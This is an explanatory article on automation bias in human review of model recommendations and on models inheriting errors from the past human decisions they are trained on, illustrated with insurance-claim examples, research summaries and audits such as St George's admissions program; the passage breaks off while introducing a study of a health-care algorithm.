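# Automation bias and inherited error in human review of model recommendations

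## What automation bias and inherited error are

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other available evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Inherited error is a mistake that a model makes because the human decisions in its training data contained the same mistake. Both can cause problems in the common arrangement where a person reviews a model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has outlined a suspicious region, or an insurance analyst may open a claim with a fraud score beside it. Organisations usually rely on the reviewer to catch the model's mistakes. Automation bias makes the reviewer less likely to catch them, and so can inherited error, because the model's mistakes may be ones that people in the same job were already prone to make.

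### One claim in four steps

In a hypothetical case, a burst pipe ruins a wooden floor, and the owner of the flat makes a genuine £2,400 claim to her insurer. She paid a local joiner in cash and has only a handwritten receipt.

1. Past reviewers decide similar claims. Over several years the insurer's staff handled 1,000 claims that came with handwritten receipts. They took such a receipt for a sign of fraud and rejected 700 of the claims. In truth only 50 of the 1,000 were fraudulent, so at least 650 of the rejections were wrong. There is no model yet, but the mistake it will inherit already exists.

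2. The insurer trains a model on those decisions. Each old claim becomes a row of data with the facts of the claim and the reviewer's verdict, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its output matches the verdicts as closely as possible. For a claim with a handwritten receipt, and nothing else to set it apart, the model puts the chance of rejection at about 70% and so recommends rejection. Inherited error enters here. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the insurer asked for a prediction of what its reviewers would do and got one.

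3. A new reviewer opens the floor claim and sees the recommendation. The file also contains dated photographs, a plumber's report and a bank statement with a matching cash withdrawal. On that evidence alone he would have paid. If he rejects the claim because the screen recommends rejection, automation bias has entered.

4. The insurer stores the new decision. The database gains one more row with the verdict "rejected", in the same format as the 700 before it. Should the insurer retrain the model next year, that row will count as further evidence against handwritten receipts, although it came partly from the model itself.

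Either error can occur without the other. Suppose the model recommended rejection because a scanner misread the date on the policy. The mistake did not come from earlier reviewers, but a reviewer who accepted it despite the evidence in the file would still show automation bias. Now suppose the new reviewer distrusts handwritten receipts himself and would have rejected the claim without the model. He agrees with an inherited error, but not because of automation bias. The stored row is the same in each case. An insurer that counts only how often its reviewers agree with the model cannot tell whether a reviewer deferred to the model, made the same mistake independently, or was right.

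### What the labels record

The verdict "rejected" is a decision label, which is a training label that records what a person decided. An outcome label records what turned out to be true, such as an investigator's later proof that the receipt was forged. In medicine, "the radiologist recommended a biopsy" is a decision label and "the biopsy found cancer" is an outcome label.

A model's accuracy depends on whether it is measured against past decisions or against the facts. On the 1,000 claims above, a model that always recommends rejection agrees with the old reviewers in 70% of cases and with the facts in 5%. The reviewers were right in at most 35% of cases, counting the 300 claims they paid and the 50 that should have been rejected. The model therefore does worse than the people it imitates, because it turns their tendency to reject claims into a fixed rule. Outcome labels only partly solve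 this problem, because an organisation often has them only for cases that an earlier decision let through or sent for investigation (selective labels), or has to use a proxy label, such as cost of care in place of need for care.

How reviewers' errors affect the model also depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors vary across similar cases, as when a tired reviewer rejects a valid claim on Friday and pays a nearly identical one on Monday. If such errors affect 5% of burst-pipe claims with printed invoices, payment is still by far the most common decision, and the model will recommend it. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of case, as with the handwritten receipts, and nothing in the decision labels distinguishes them from a valid claims-handling rule. More data of the same kind will not remove them. Random errors can also do harm, particularly for unusual claims,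 where a few errors may make up most of the relevant training data.

### What can go wrong in the review

Several terms describe the reviewer's side. The examples are invented.

| Term | In medicine | In fraud review |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: favouring the recommendation over other evidence | A doctor reaches the right diagnosis, then drops it when the software suggests another | An analyst finds records that support a claim, then sets them aside on seeing a high fraud score |
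| Commission error: acting on a wrong recommendation | A radiologist orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow | An analyst blocks an honest customer's payment because the model recommended it |
| Omission error: missing a problem because the system did not flag it | A radiologist passes over a visible tumour that the software left unmarked | An analyst pays for a staged accident that raised no alert |
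| Over-reliance: accepting recommendations that are wrong | A doctor accepts eight of ten wrong doses from a prescribing system | An analyst confirms eight of ten false alerts |
| Under-reliance: rejecting recommendations that are right | A doctor dismisses correct warnings about a drug interaction | An analyst clears payments that the model rightly flagged |

Commission and omission errors are single mistakes, while over-reliance and under-reliance are patterns across many cases. Researchers measure automation bias by over-reliance, ideally compared with what the same reviewers would have decided unaided. A low rate of over-reliance does not by itself show that reviewers are judging well, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a rate of zero but would also reject everything the model got right. In the older literature, Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation*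 called over-reliance "misuse" and used "disuse" for something close to under-reliance.

### Where the idea came from

The concern predates the term "automation bias". *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Engineers had automated the normal running of a system and left an operator to watch for faults. They had installed the automatic system because it could do the job better than the operator, yet they expected the operator to check that it was working.

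Bainbridge gave two reasons why this fails. First, vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She observed that making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Second, the operator has no standard for checking the computer's decisions, which makes monitoring them what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, more quickly and by more exact criteria, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see on what grounds the human should overrule it.

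The half-hour limit applies less directly to the claims reviewer, because he opens a new file every few minutes instead of watching a steady dial. The missing standard is just as much a problem for him, and so is another she raised, that skills decay without use. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A reviewer who has only ever worked with the recommendation in view has had little chance to learn how well he judges a file without it.

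In the 1990s, a group around Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, named the problem automation bias and began to count errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airline-style "glass cockpits", which use computer displays, work through scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. They defined automation bias by those errors, which arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In this heuristic, or mental shortcut, the pilot accepts the aid's message without checking the other instruments.

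In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the joint work, Skitka described a simpler experiment with 80 undergraduates at a desktop flight simulation. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The other instruments on the screen always showed the right answer, and the aided students knew that these were accurate and that the aid could fail.

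Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. It gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving overall accuracy once it failed on roughly one event in five, though students might well have treated such an aid differently. Whether to remove an aid therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how serious each kind of error is, not only on whether it produces automation bias.

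The aided students followed the aid when it contradicted the gauges, even though they underestimated its reliability. They put it at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for correct instructions, when the true figure was 94% for both, so blind faith does not explain the result. It is uncertain how far this applies to a professional reviewing a claims file. The students had less experience and less at stake, but they also had gauges they knew to be perfect, and a claims file seldom contains evidence that reliable.

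### Judgement or attention

People sometimes follow an aid they half distrust, even when a gauge on the same screen shows the right answer. They may see the gauge but give it too little weight, which would be a fault of judgement, or they may never properly take it in. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and argued that attention plays a central part.

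Parasuraman and Manzey's review joined two mostly separate bodies of research. Studies of complacency examined operators who monitor an automated system poorly. They found complacency in both experts and beginners when manual tasks competed with the automated task for attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Studies of automation bias examined the use of decision aids, and researchers tended to group it with other decision-making biases. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that automation bias also depends on attention. In their model, both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automated system.

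Skitka's experiment only partly fits this account. The joystick task was continuous and demanded more steady attention than anything else on the screen, and complacency appears under those conditions. But the aided students tracked the target no better than the others, so if they withdrew attention from the gauges, it did not visibly improve their tracking.

For the claims reviewer, the distinction affects the remedy. If he reads the bank statement but discounts it, telling him how often the model is wrong about handwritten receipts may help. It won't help if his daily quota leaves him no time to open the statement. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A review of past experiments can't establish the claim about training and instructions, because it can show only that the methods people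 had tried did not work, not that every method must fail.

### The current description

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts, lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy. It defines the bias much as the cockpit researchers did, as relying too heavily on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. According to the report, the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

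Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effect of effort also matters for review queues. An organisation discourages disagreement if it lets reviewers confirm a rejection with one click but makes them write a paragraph to overturn it.

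Bengio and colleagues describe remedies more hopefully than the 2010 review does. They report research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. They also mention proposals for "reliance drills", in which an employer tests its staff for over-reliance, but warn that results depend heavily on context. They cover only the reviewer's half of the problem. Inherited error fits more naturally under bias in AI systems, which the 2025 edition covered but the 2026 edition left out when it narrowed its scope to emerging risks.

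*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of it. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, this duty will start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under Annex I. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn the claims reviewer about over-reliance, but his employer decides how many files he must close in a day.

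## When a model trained on past decisions repeats their errors

A model does not automatically copy its reviewers' mistakes, and a small example makes clear how much depends on where those mistakes fall.

Suppose an insurer's reviewers have handled 1,000 valid claims, 100 for each of ten types, such as burst pipes, storm damage and stolen bicycles. The reviewers wrongly rejected 100 claims in all. The insurer trains a model on their decisions, and for each type of claim the model recommends whatever the reviewers usually did.

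If the mistakes were spread evenly, the reviewers rejected ten claims of each type and paid ninety. The model then approves every claim, because payment was the usual decision for each type, and it inherits no errors. If all 100 mistakes fell on stolen bicycles, the reviewers rejected every bicycle claim, and the model will too. The reviewers' overall error rate is 10% in both cases, so the insurer cannot predict from that rate alone which model it will get.

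| Where the 100 wrong rejections fell | What the model recommends | Valid claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on each of the ten types | Pay everything | 0 |
| 40 on bicycles, 60 spread over the other types | Pay everything | 0 |
| 60 on bicycles, 40 spread over the other types | Reject bicycles, pay the rest | 100 |
| 100 on bicycles | Reject bicycles, pay the rest | 100 |

The jump between the second and third rows occurs because the model follows the majority. Once reviewers reject more than half of a type, the model rejects all of it, so the 40 bicycle owners whom the reviewers would have paid also get nothing.

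The good result in the first row requires the model to have enough examples of each type of claim. If a type has only three past claims, the same 10% error rate gives about a 3% chance that reviewers wrongly rejected most of them. The result also requires the insurer to use the usual decision rather than just a score. A model that has correctly learned the reviewers' behaviour gives every claim a 10% chance of rejection, so an insurer that holds up every claim scoring above 5% would hold up all 1,000.

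Whether a reviewer's error is random or systematic for a model depends on the fields the model can use, whatever caused the error. If the database has no field that distinguishes bicycles from other claims, the model can learn only that reviewers reject one claim in ten, and it approves everything, including bicycles. But a model can also learn mistakes that look random to the reviewers who made them. If tired reviewers reject more claims on Fridays, and the database records the day, a model can learn to score Friday's claims as riskier.

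### Models of human judges

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula that imitates an expert could be more accurate than the expert. He reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, each of whom had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. They had only each patient's eleven scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

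For each psychologist, Goldberg built a linear model, a weighted sum of the eleven scores. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had .31. The gain was small, but 86% of the models did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better.

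His explanation was that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is bored, ill or distracted may rate the same profile differently on different days, while the formula always gives it the same score. But a formula also throws away anything the psychologist noticed that a weighted sum cannot express, such as an unusual combination of scores. Goldberg set one effect against the other:

advantage of the model = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

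Rₛ measures how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the judge's ratings, and Rₑ how closely the best weighted sum can reproduce the diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, and it measures how far the judge was right to depart from his own formula. The part before the minus sign is the gain from consistency, and the part after it is the loss of insight. With the study's average values (G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77, C = .08), the gain is about .07 and the loss about .05, which is roughly the difference Goldberg observed.

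He also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of the average did slightly worse, at .33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency and left the model little to improve.

Something similar happens when an insurer trains one model on the decisions of many reviewers. Suppose one reviewer in ten wrongly distrusts handwritten receipts. His error is systematic, but if the insurer assigns files at random, he misjudges only a tenth of those claims, and the model follows the other nine reviewers. This protection disappears if the insurer sends him all the claims with handwritten receipts, or if his colleagues share his distrust. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece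 of information is worth, a model of their judgements will misuse it too.

Robyn Dawes found the same advantage for models in university admissions in 1971. In his 1979 account, the admissions committee of the University of Oregon's psychology department rated applicants, and the faculty later rated those who became students. The committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's, while a linear model of the committee's ratings correlated .25. The committee's figure came from just 23 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

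However, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gave reasons to doubt that such models succeed by extracting an expert's sound policy from his inconsistent behaviour. If they did, the expert's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five data sets, including Goldberg's and the Oregon admissions. They fixed only the direction of each factor, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour.

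On average, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges. For the Oregon ratings they did better, with a correlation of .39 against .25. Weighting every factor equally did better than the models of the judges in all five sets, with a correlation of .48 for Oregon. The experts had known which factors to consider and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but their judgement of how much each should count added little. At Oregon it may have reduced accuracy, since a model that used the committee's weights was less accurate than one that ignored them. This would be expected if the model had inherited the committee's errors in weighting.

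Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the judges outperformed models of themselves. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and the officers were right about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the models. Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for some very lopsided financial ratios and found the reverse, that 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Whether a model improves on its judge can therefore depend on how the analyst scales the inputs.

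These results are good evidence that imitation can remove random error, at least for tasks where a few numerical facts carry most of the information. But they give no reason to expect it to remove an error that the judges shared. The Oregon study also could not show how the rejected applicants would have done, because the faculty rated only admitted students.

### Noise as an accidental experiment

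The Oregon data had selective labels. In such data, random errors can cancel out, and they can also provide information that a consistent decision-maker would never have collected.

Cowgill (2020) made this argument about hiring in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. In his mathematical model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. One type of candidate is more likely to pass the interview, but the recruiter is biased towards the other. The recruiter's choices also contain noise from random influences such as mood or the weather, so the better type sometimes gets an interview. The employer's database contains a 1 for each candidate who received an offer after an interview and a 0 for everyone else, including those who were never interviewed. An algorithm trained on these labels then always picks the type with the higher predicted score.

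Suppose the better type passes 60% of its interviews and the other type 30%, and the recruiter makes 100 choices. If noise leads her to interview the better type 40 times, the database will contain 24 successes for the better type and 18 for the other. The algorithm will choose the better type every time, which corrects her bias. If she interviews the better type only 20 times, the database will contain 12 successes for the better type and 24 for the other. The algorithm will never choose the better type, and it will do worse than the recruiter, who chose it one time in five.

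The break-even point in this example is one interview in three. It falls as the difference between the candidates grows. With pass rates of 90% and 10%, the better type needs only one interview in ten. Severe mistakes in judging quality therefore take less noise to correct than slight ones. Without any noise, the recruiter never interviews the better type, and the algorithm reproduces her choices exactly.

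Even when the algorithm makes the right choice, it underrates the better type. With 40 interviews, the better type has four recorded successes for every three of the other type, although its true pass rate is twice as high. Cowgill shows that the distortion disappears completely only if the recruiter picked at random, which no employer wants.

He argues that an algorithm fits past records best when the recruiters were consistent, but it cannot correct the bias of consistent recruiters. An engineer who chooses projects by how well a model predicts past decisions will therefore tend to avoid the cases where the model could have improved on those decisions.

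The argument depends on assumptions that a real hiring process may not meet. The noise must be unrelated to the candidates' quality, and the recruiter must not be able to see anything useful that is missing from the data. The basic version also assumes that the interview results are accurate. If interviewers unfairly mark the better type down too far, no amount of noise in the selection will help. In the example with pass rates of 60% and 30%, this happens when the records credit the better type with fewer than half of the passes it deserved.

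Cowgill tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications, counting a job offer as success. For a random share of applicants, the algorithm overrode the human screeners' decisions. Candidates whom the algorithm chose but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass a face-to-face interview and receive an offer than candidates whom both would have chosen. The interviews were double-blind, so the interviewers' opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to explain the result. The algorithm also selected more women, more members of racial minorities and more graduates of less selective colleges.

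As the theory predicts, the gains came mainly from candidates whom screeners had usually rejected but had treated inconsistently. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with historical records, because the company interviewed people its screeners would have rejected. But the evidence comes from one company and one kind of job, and it does not show that recruiters elsewhere are inconsistent enough for the same method to work.

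### When bias against a group makes the model favour it

In Cowgill's database, a candidate who never had an interview looks the same as one who failed. An engineer could instead leave out everyone whose outcome is unknown. Rambachan and Roth (2020) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that leaving these people out can reverse the effect of a decision-maker's bias.

Their main example is a police search for illegal goods. An officer stops a pedestrian and estimates the chance that he is carrying something. The officer uses facts that will go into the database, such as the pedestrian's age and the place and time of the stop, and also things that will not, such as how he behaves. A search is worthwhile if the estimated chance is high enough, but a biased officer accepts a lower chance for one group. In symbols, the officer searches when

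E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the estimated chance that the pedestrian is carrying something (Y), given the recorded facts (X), the unrecorded ones (U) and his race (R). R is 1 for the group the officer is biased against and 0 for everyone else. The cost of a search is c, and τ is the strength of the bias.

In an invented example, two groups of 100 pedestrians look identical in the records. In each group, 10% of the 50 people who behave calmly carry something illegal, as do 40% of the 50 who behave nervously, so the true rate in both groups is 25%. The officers are biased against group B, so they require only a 5% chance of finding something before they search someone from that group, compared with 30% for group A.

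In group A the police search only the 50 nervous people and find 20 who are carrying something, a success rate of 40%. In group B they search all 100 people and find 25. A data scientist then trains a model on the searches. The database has no field for nervousness, so the model predicts a 40% risk for everyone in group A and a 25% risk for everyone in group B. If the police then searched only people with a predicted risk above 30%, they would search only group A.

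Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Each prediction is the true average for people with the same recorded facts, plus an excess that arises because officers chose to search people who behaved suspiciously. The excess is 15 percentage points for group A and zero for group B, where officers searched everyone. As bias against a group grows, its excess shrinks or stays the same, and the predictions for the other group do not change.

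The result depends on all three conditions: outcomes exist only for people who were searched, the officers' bias shifts the threshold, and officers have useful information that the database lacks. If the database recorded behaviour, the model would predict 40% for nervous people and 10% for calm people whenever it had searches to learn from, and the officers' bias would not affect those figures.

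With the same officers and the same pedestrians, a different choice of label brings the bias back:

| What the model predicts | Whom it learns from | Group A | Group B | Effect of the officers' bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds something | People who were searched | 40% | 25% | Reversed |
| Whether the officer searches | Everyone | 50% | 100% | Inherited |
| Whether the officer searches and finds something | Everyone, with those not searched counted as carrying nothing | 20% | 25% | Inherited |

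A model that predicts the officer's decision inherits the bias because the decision is the label. Counting unsearched people as innocent has a similar effect because the label then depends partly on whether officers searched the person, and they searched people in group A less often. Rambachan and Roth note that this kind of label is common in some medical applications, where the equivalent is counting an untested patient as healthy.

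An insurer can make the same choice without noticing it. Suppose its analysts send nearly every claim with a handwritten receipt to an investigator, but refer other claims only when something else looks wrong. The investigators will clear most of the claims with handwritten receipts, so a model trained on their findings will rate such claims as fairly safe, while a model trained to predict the analysts' referrals will rate them as highly suspicious. If the analysts reject these claims without investigation, the insurer has no findings on which to train the less biased model.

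The reversal also occurs when bias leads to fewer recorded outcomes for a group, as in hiring. A manager biased against a group hires only its strongest applicants, including those with strengths that the application form does not capture. A model trained on the performance of people already hired will overestimate new applicants from that group, because it generalises those strengths to all of them. The error therefore favours the group that the manager was biased against. Similarly, if an employer has deliberately lowered the bar for a group, the model may underestimate that group's applicants.

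This seems to conflict with Cowgill, whose algorithm can reduce bias even though it counts candidates without an interview as failures, because he makes a different comparison. Rambachan and Roth study how a model's predictions change as the people behind its data become more biased, and with this label the predictions get worse for the disfavoured group. In Cowgill's example, the prediction for the better type also falls as the recruiter interviews it less often. But he compares the algorithm with the recruiter, and an algorithm can inherit some of her bias and still treat the better candidates more fairly than she did.

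Bias reversal means only that the model treats a group more favourably than it would if it had learned from unbiased decision-makers. This does not guarantee fairness either, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the resulting treatment is fair.

They also found that random errors in the officers' estimates do not change the direction of any of the three results, provided that the errors are unrelated to what the officers privately observe and follow a fairly ordinary statistical pattern. Removing race from the model's inputs, however, can change the direction. If other fields, such as location, reveal race completely, the model behaves as before. If they reveal it only partly, the extra searches of one group also alter the predictions for people in the other group with similar records, and the gap between the groups can move in either direction. An organisation that deletes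 a sensitive field may therefore stop the model from reversing a bias as easily as it stops the model from inheriting one.

To illustrate the theory, Rambachan and Roth used records of New York City's "stop, question and frisk" programme from 2008 to 2013, covering more than four million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They kept only the stops that led to a search and estimated each person's risk from the recorded details and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then used a risk threshold, stricter or looser for African Americans, to choose which searches to treat as if they had never happened. This let them control the amount of bias. They trained models on the remaining data without the officer's stated reason, which stood in for the unrecorded information.

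As the simulated bias against African Americans increased, a model trained only on search outcomes placed fewer of them in the riskier half of its predictions, while models trained on either of the other two labels placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the effect is large enough to appear in realistic data. It cannot show how often reversal happens in practice, because the researchers created the bias and chose which information to hide.

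### When the outcome itself is a poor measure

All of this assumes that the outcome is measured without bias, as Rambachan and Roth state. In their policing example, the assumption fails if officers plant evidence on African Americans or ignore evidence against white people. In insurance, it fails if investigators search harder for fraud in some claims than in others.

Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts. Investigators prove 80% of the frauds in one district, where they have an office, and 40% in the other. The records will show fraud rates of 8% and 4%, and a model trained on them will rate customers in the first district as twice as risky. "Proved fraudulent" is a proxy label here, because the insurer wants to predict fraud but can only record proof. A proxy that misses the same share of true cases everywhere is harmless, at least for ranking cases. It creates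 a systematic error when that share varies with one of the model's inputs, such as district. Investigating every claim would remove the problem of selective labels, but this error would remain if investigators still worked less thoroughly in the second district. Nothing would look wrong, because no field in the database would be empty. Audits have found faulty proxies in real systems.

An organisation without good proxies for outcomes might train its model on plain facts instead of past verdicts or uncertain outcomes. It could ask people whether a receipt is handwritten or an invoice lacks an address, and then apply its written rules automatically. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it produced harsher judgements than people make when asked directly whether a case breaks the rule.

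The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Twenty people gave each item descriptive labels by answering only whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a person said yes to any of the three, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another twenty people gave normative labels by reading the rule and saying whether the item broke it.

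The descriptive labels produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree because the rule depends only on the features. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For eleven of the twelve features, people who judged violations were also less likely to report the feature itself. Nearly 38% of the meal images received significantly different labels under the two methods, as did 63% of those on which the people giving descriptive labels often disagreed.

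Missing context does not seem to explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, and this group's answers still differed from the normative labels. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Ruling that a medium-sized dog must leave a building could harm its owner, whereas calling the dog "large" is at worst a bad description.

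The models reproduced the difference. The researchers trained one set of models on descriptive labels and another on normative labels, then tested both on new items with normative labels. Under every code, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more likely to predict violations where people had found none. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did when random errors were added to between 20% and 40% of the training labels. This fits the example of the ten types of claim, because a model can average out a good deal of random error but learns even a modest shift in one direction.

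The study measures how far a model departs from human verdicts, so it treats those verdicts as the standard. That is reasonable for a dress code, which means roughly what people take it to mean, but less so for fraud, because whether a claim is genuine doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision, and leniency may be a mistake. The participants were also not trained adjudicators, and they applied invented rules with nothing at stake. The gap between facts and verdicts may be smaller or larger for professional reviewers.

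Balagopalan and colleagues propose collecting new verdicts for the purpose, under conditions designed to limit bias, rather than going back to old ones, which may contain the biases of the people who gave them. They acknowledge that this costs much more than using records an organisation already has. A cheaper step is to keep the existing model but test it on cases that people have judged directly against the rule. The insurer could ask experienced reviewers to decide a sample of claims using each claim's full file, without seeing the model's recommendation or the original verdict.

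## Audits of models built from past decisions

Auditors who find errors in a model still have to work out where the errors came from. An insurer's model that wrongly rejects claims with handwritten receipts may have inherited the error from earlier reviewers, or it may be inaccurate for another reason, perhaps because it had too few such claims to learn from. If it rejects more claims from one district than from another, fraud may be more common in that district, or the insurer's threshold may affect that district more. To show that an error is inherited, an auditor needs evidence that the earlier decisions were wrong about a particular kind of case and that the model is wrong about the same kind of case in the same direction.

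Auditors rarely get both. In the five cases below, what they could establish depended largely on what the training label recorded and whether they had access to the label.

| Model | Purpose | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| St George's admissions program | Choose which applicants to interview | Selectors' gradings of applicants |
| US care-management algorithm | Choose patients for extra help | Cost of the patient's care in the following year |
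| Knee X-ray model | Measure how severe a patient's arthritis is | Pain reported by the patient |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Choose benefit recipients to investigate | Whether a past investigation found a breach of the rules |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Choose benefit applications to investigate | Whether a past case was "investigation-worthy" |

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first screening of student applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's assessors rejected about three-quarters of its 2,500 annual applicants on the written form alone, and around 70% of those they interviewed got an offer. Franglen, an assessor himself, wanted to save time and hoped that a program would be more consistent than his colleagues,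 the advantage Goldberg had found in models of psychologists.

Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported in *A Blot on the Profession*, an article in the British Medical Journal, that Franglen studied how the selectors made their choices, and that he adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with their gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Franglen wrote the rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he judged the program by how closely it matched the selectors, so their gradings served the same purpose as decision labels.

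The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It gave less favourable scores to women and to applicants it classed as non-Caucasian. When an internal committee noticed that name and place of birth affected the scores, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make little difference.

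Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the effect in late 1986. In Collier (2020), *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, he describes coming across an administrator, William Evans, processing an application. Collier asked him to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19. Entering the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian gave 37. High scores counted against applicants, so the school would have interviewed the applicant in the first case and rejected them in the second. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential.

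Collier had changed sex and race together, so his test could not separate their effects. He and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The commission found a penalty of up to 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for women. These add up to 18, the difference Collier had seen, although IEEE Spectrum describes the points as subtracted rather than added. The commission estimated that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race.

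Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program reflected existing bias and added none. Of the five cases, this one gives the clearest evidence of inherited error, because Franglen set out to copy the selectors and tested whether he had succeeded. But the match between program and selectors does not prove that their biases were equally strong. IEEE Spectrum treats the 90–95% as a rate of agreement. At that rate, the program and the selectors would have disagreed on 100 to 200 of every 2,000 applicants, more than the 60 who may have suffered from the bias. The selectors could therefore have been somewhat more or less fair than the program without changing the overall figure much. Settling the question would require comparing the selectors' own gradings of similar applicants with European and non-European names.

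The inquiry could not show how St George's compared with other schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but nobody knew the share among each school's applicants. The commission therefore recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form so that schools could check.

The commission did not serve a formal notice on the school, which offered places to three applicants it had turned down. Hansard's *St George's medical school*, a ministerial answer in Parliament, records that the school accepted the findings and revised its admissions procedures, and that the government planned talks on monitoring applications nationally. The problem was wider than one program. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the country's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing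 for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which the researchers took as a sign of direct discrimination. The figures combine all the schools, so they do not show whether St George's had improved.

### Cost of care as a measure of need

Anyone who could change two fields on a screen could expose the bias at St George's. The bias in the next case was harder to detect because the algorithm did not use race and passed the obvious test of fairness.

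*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

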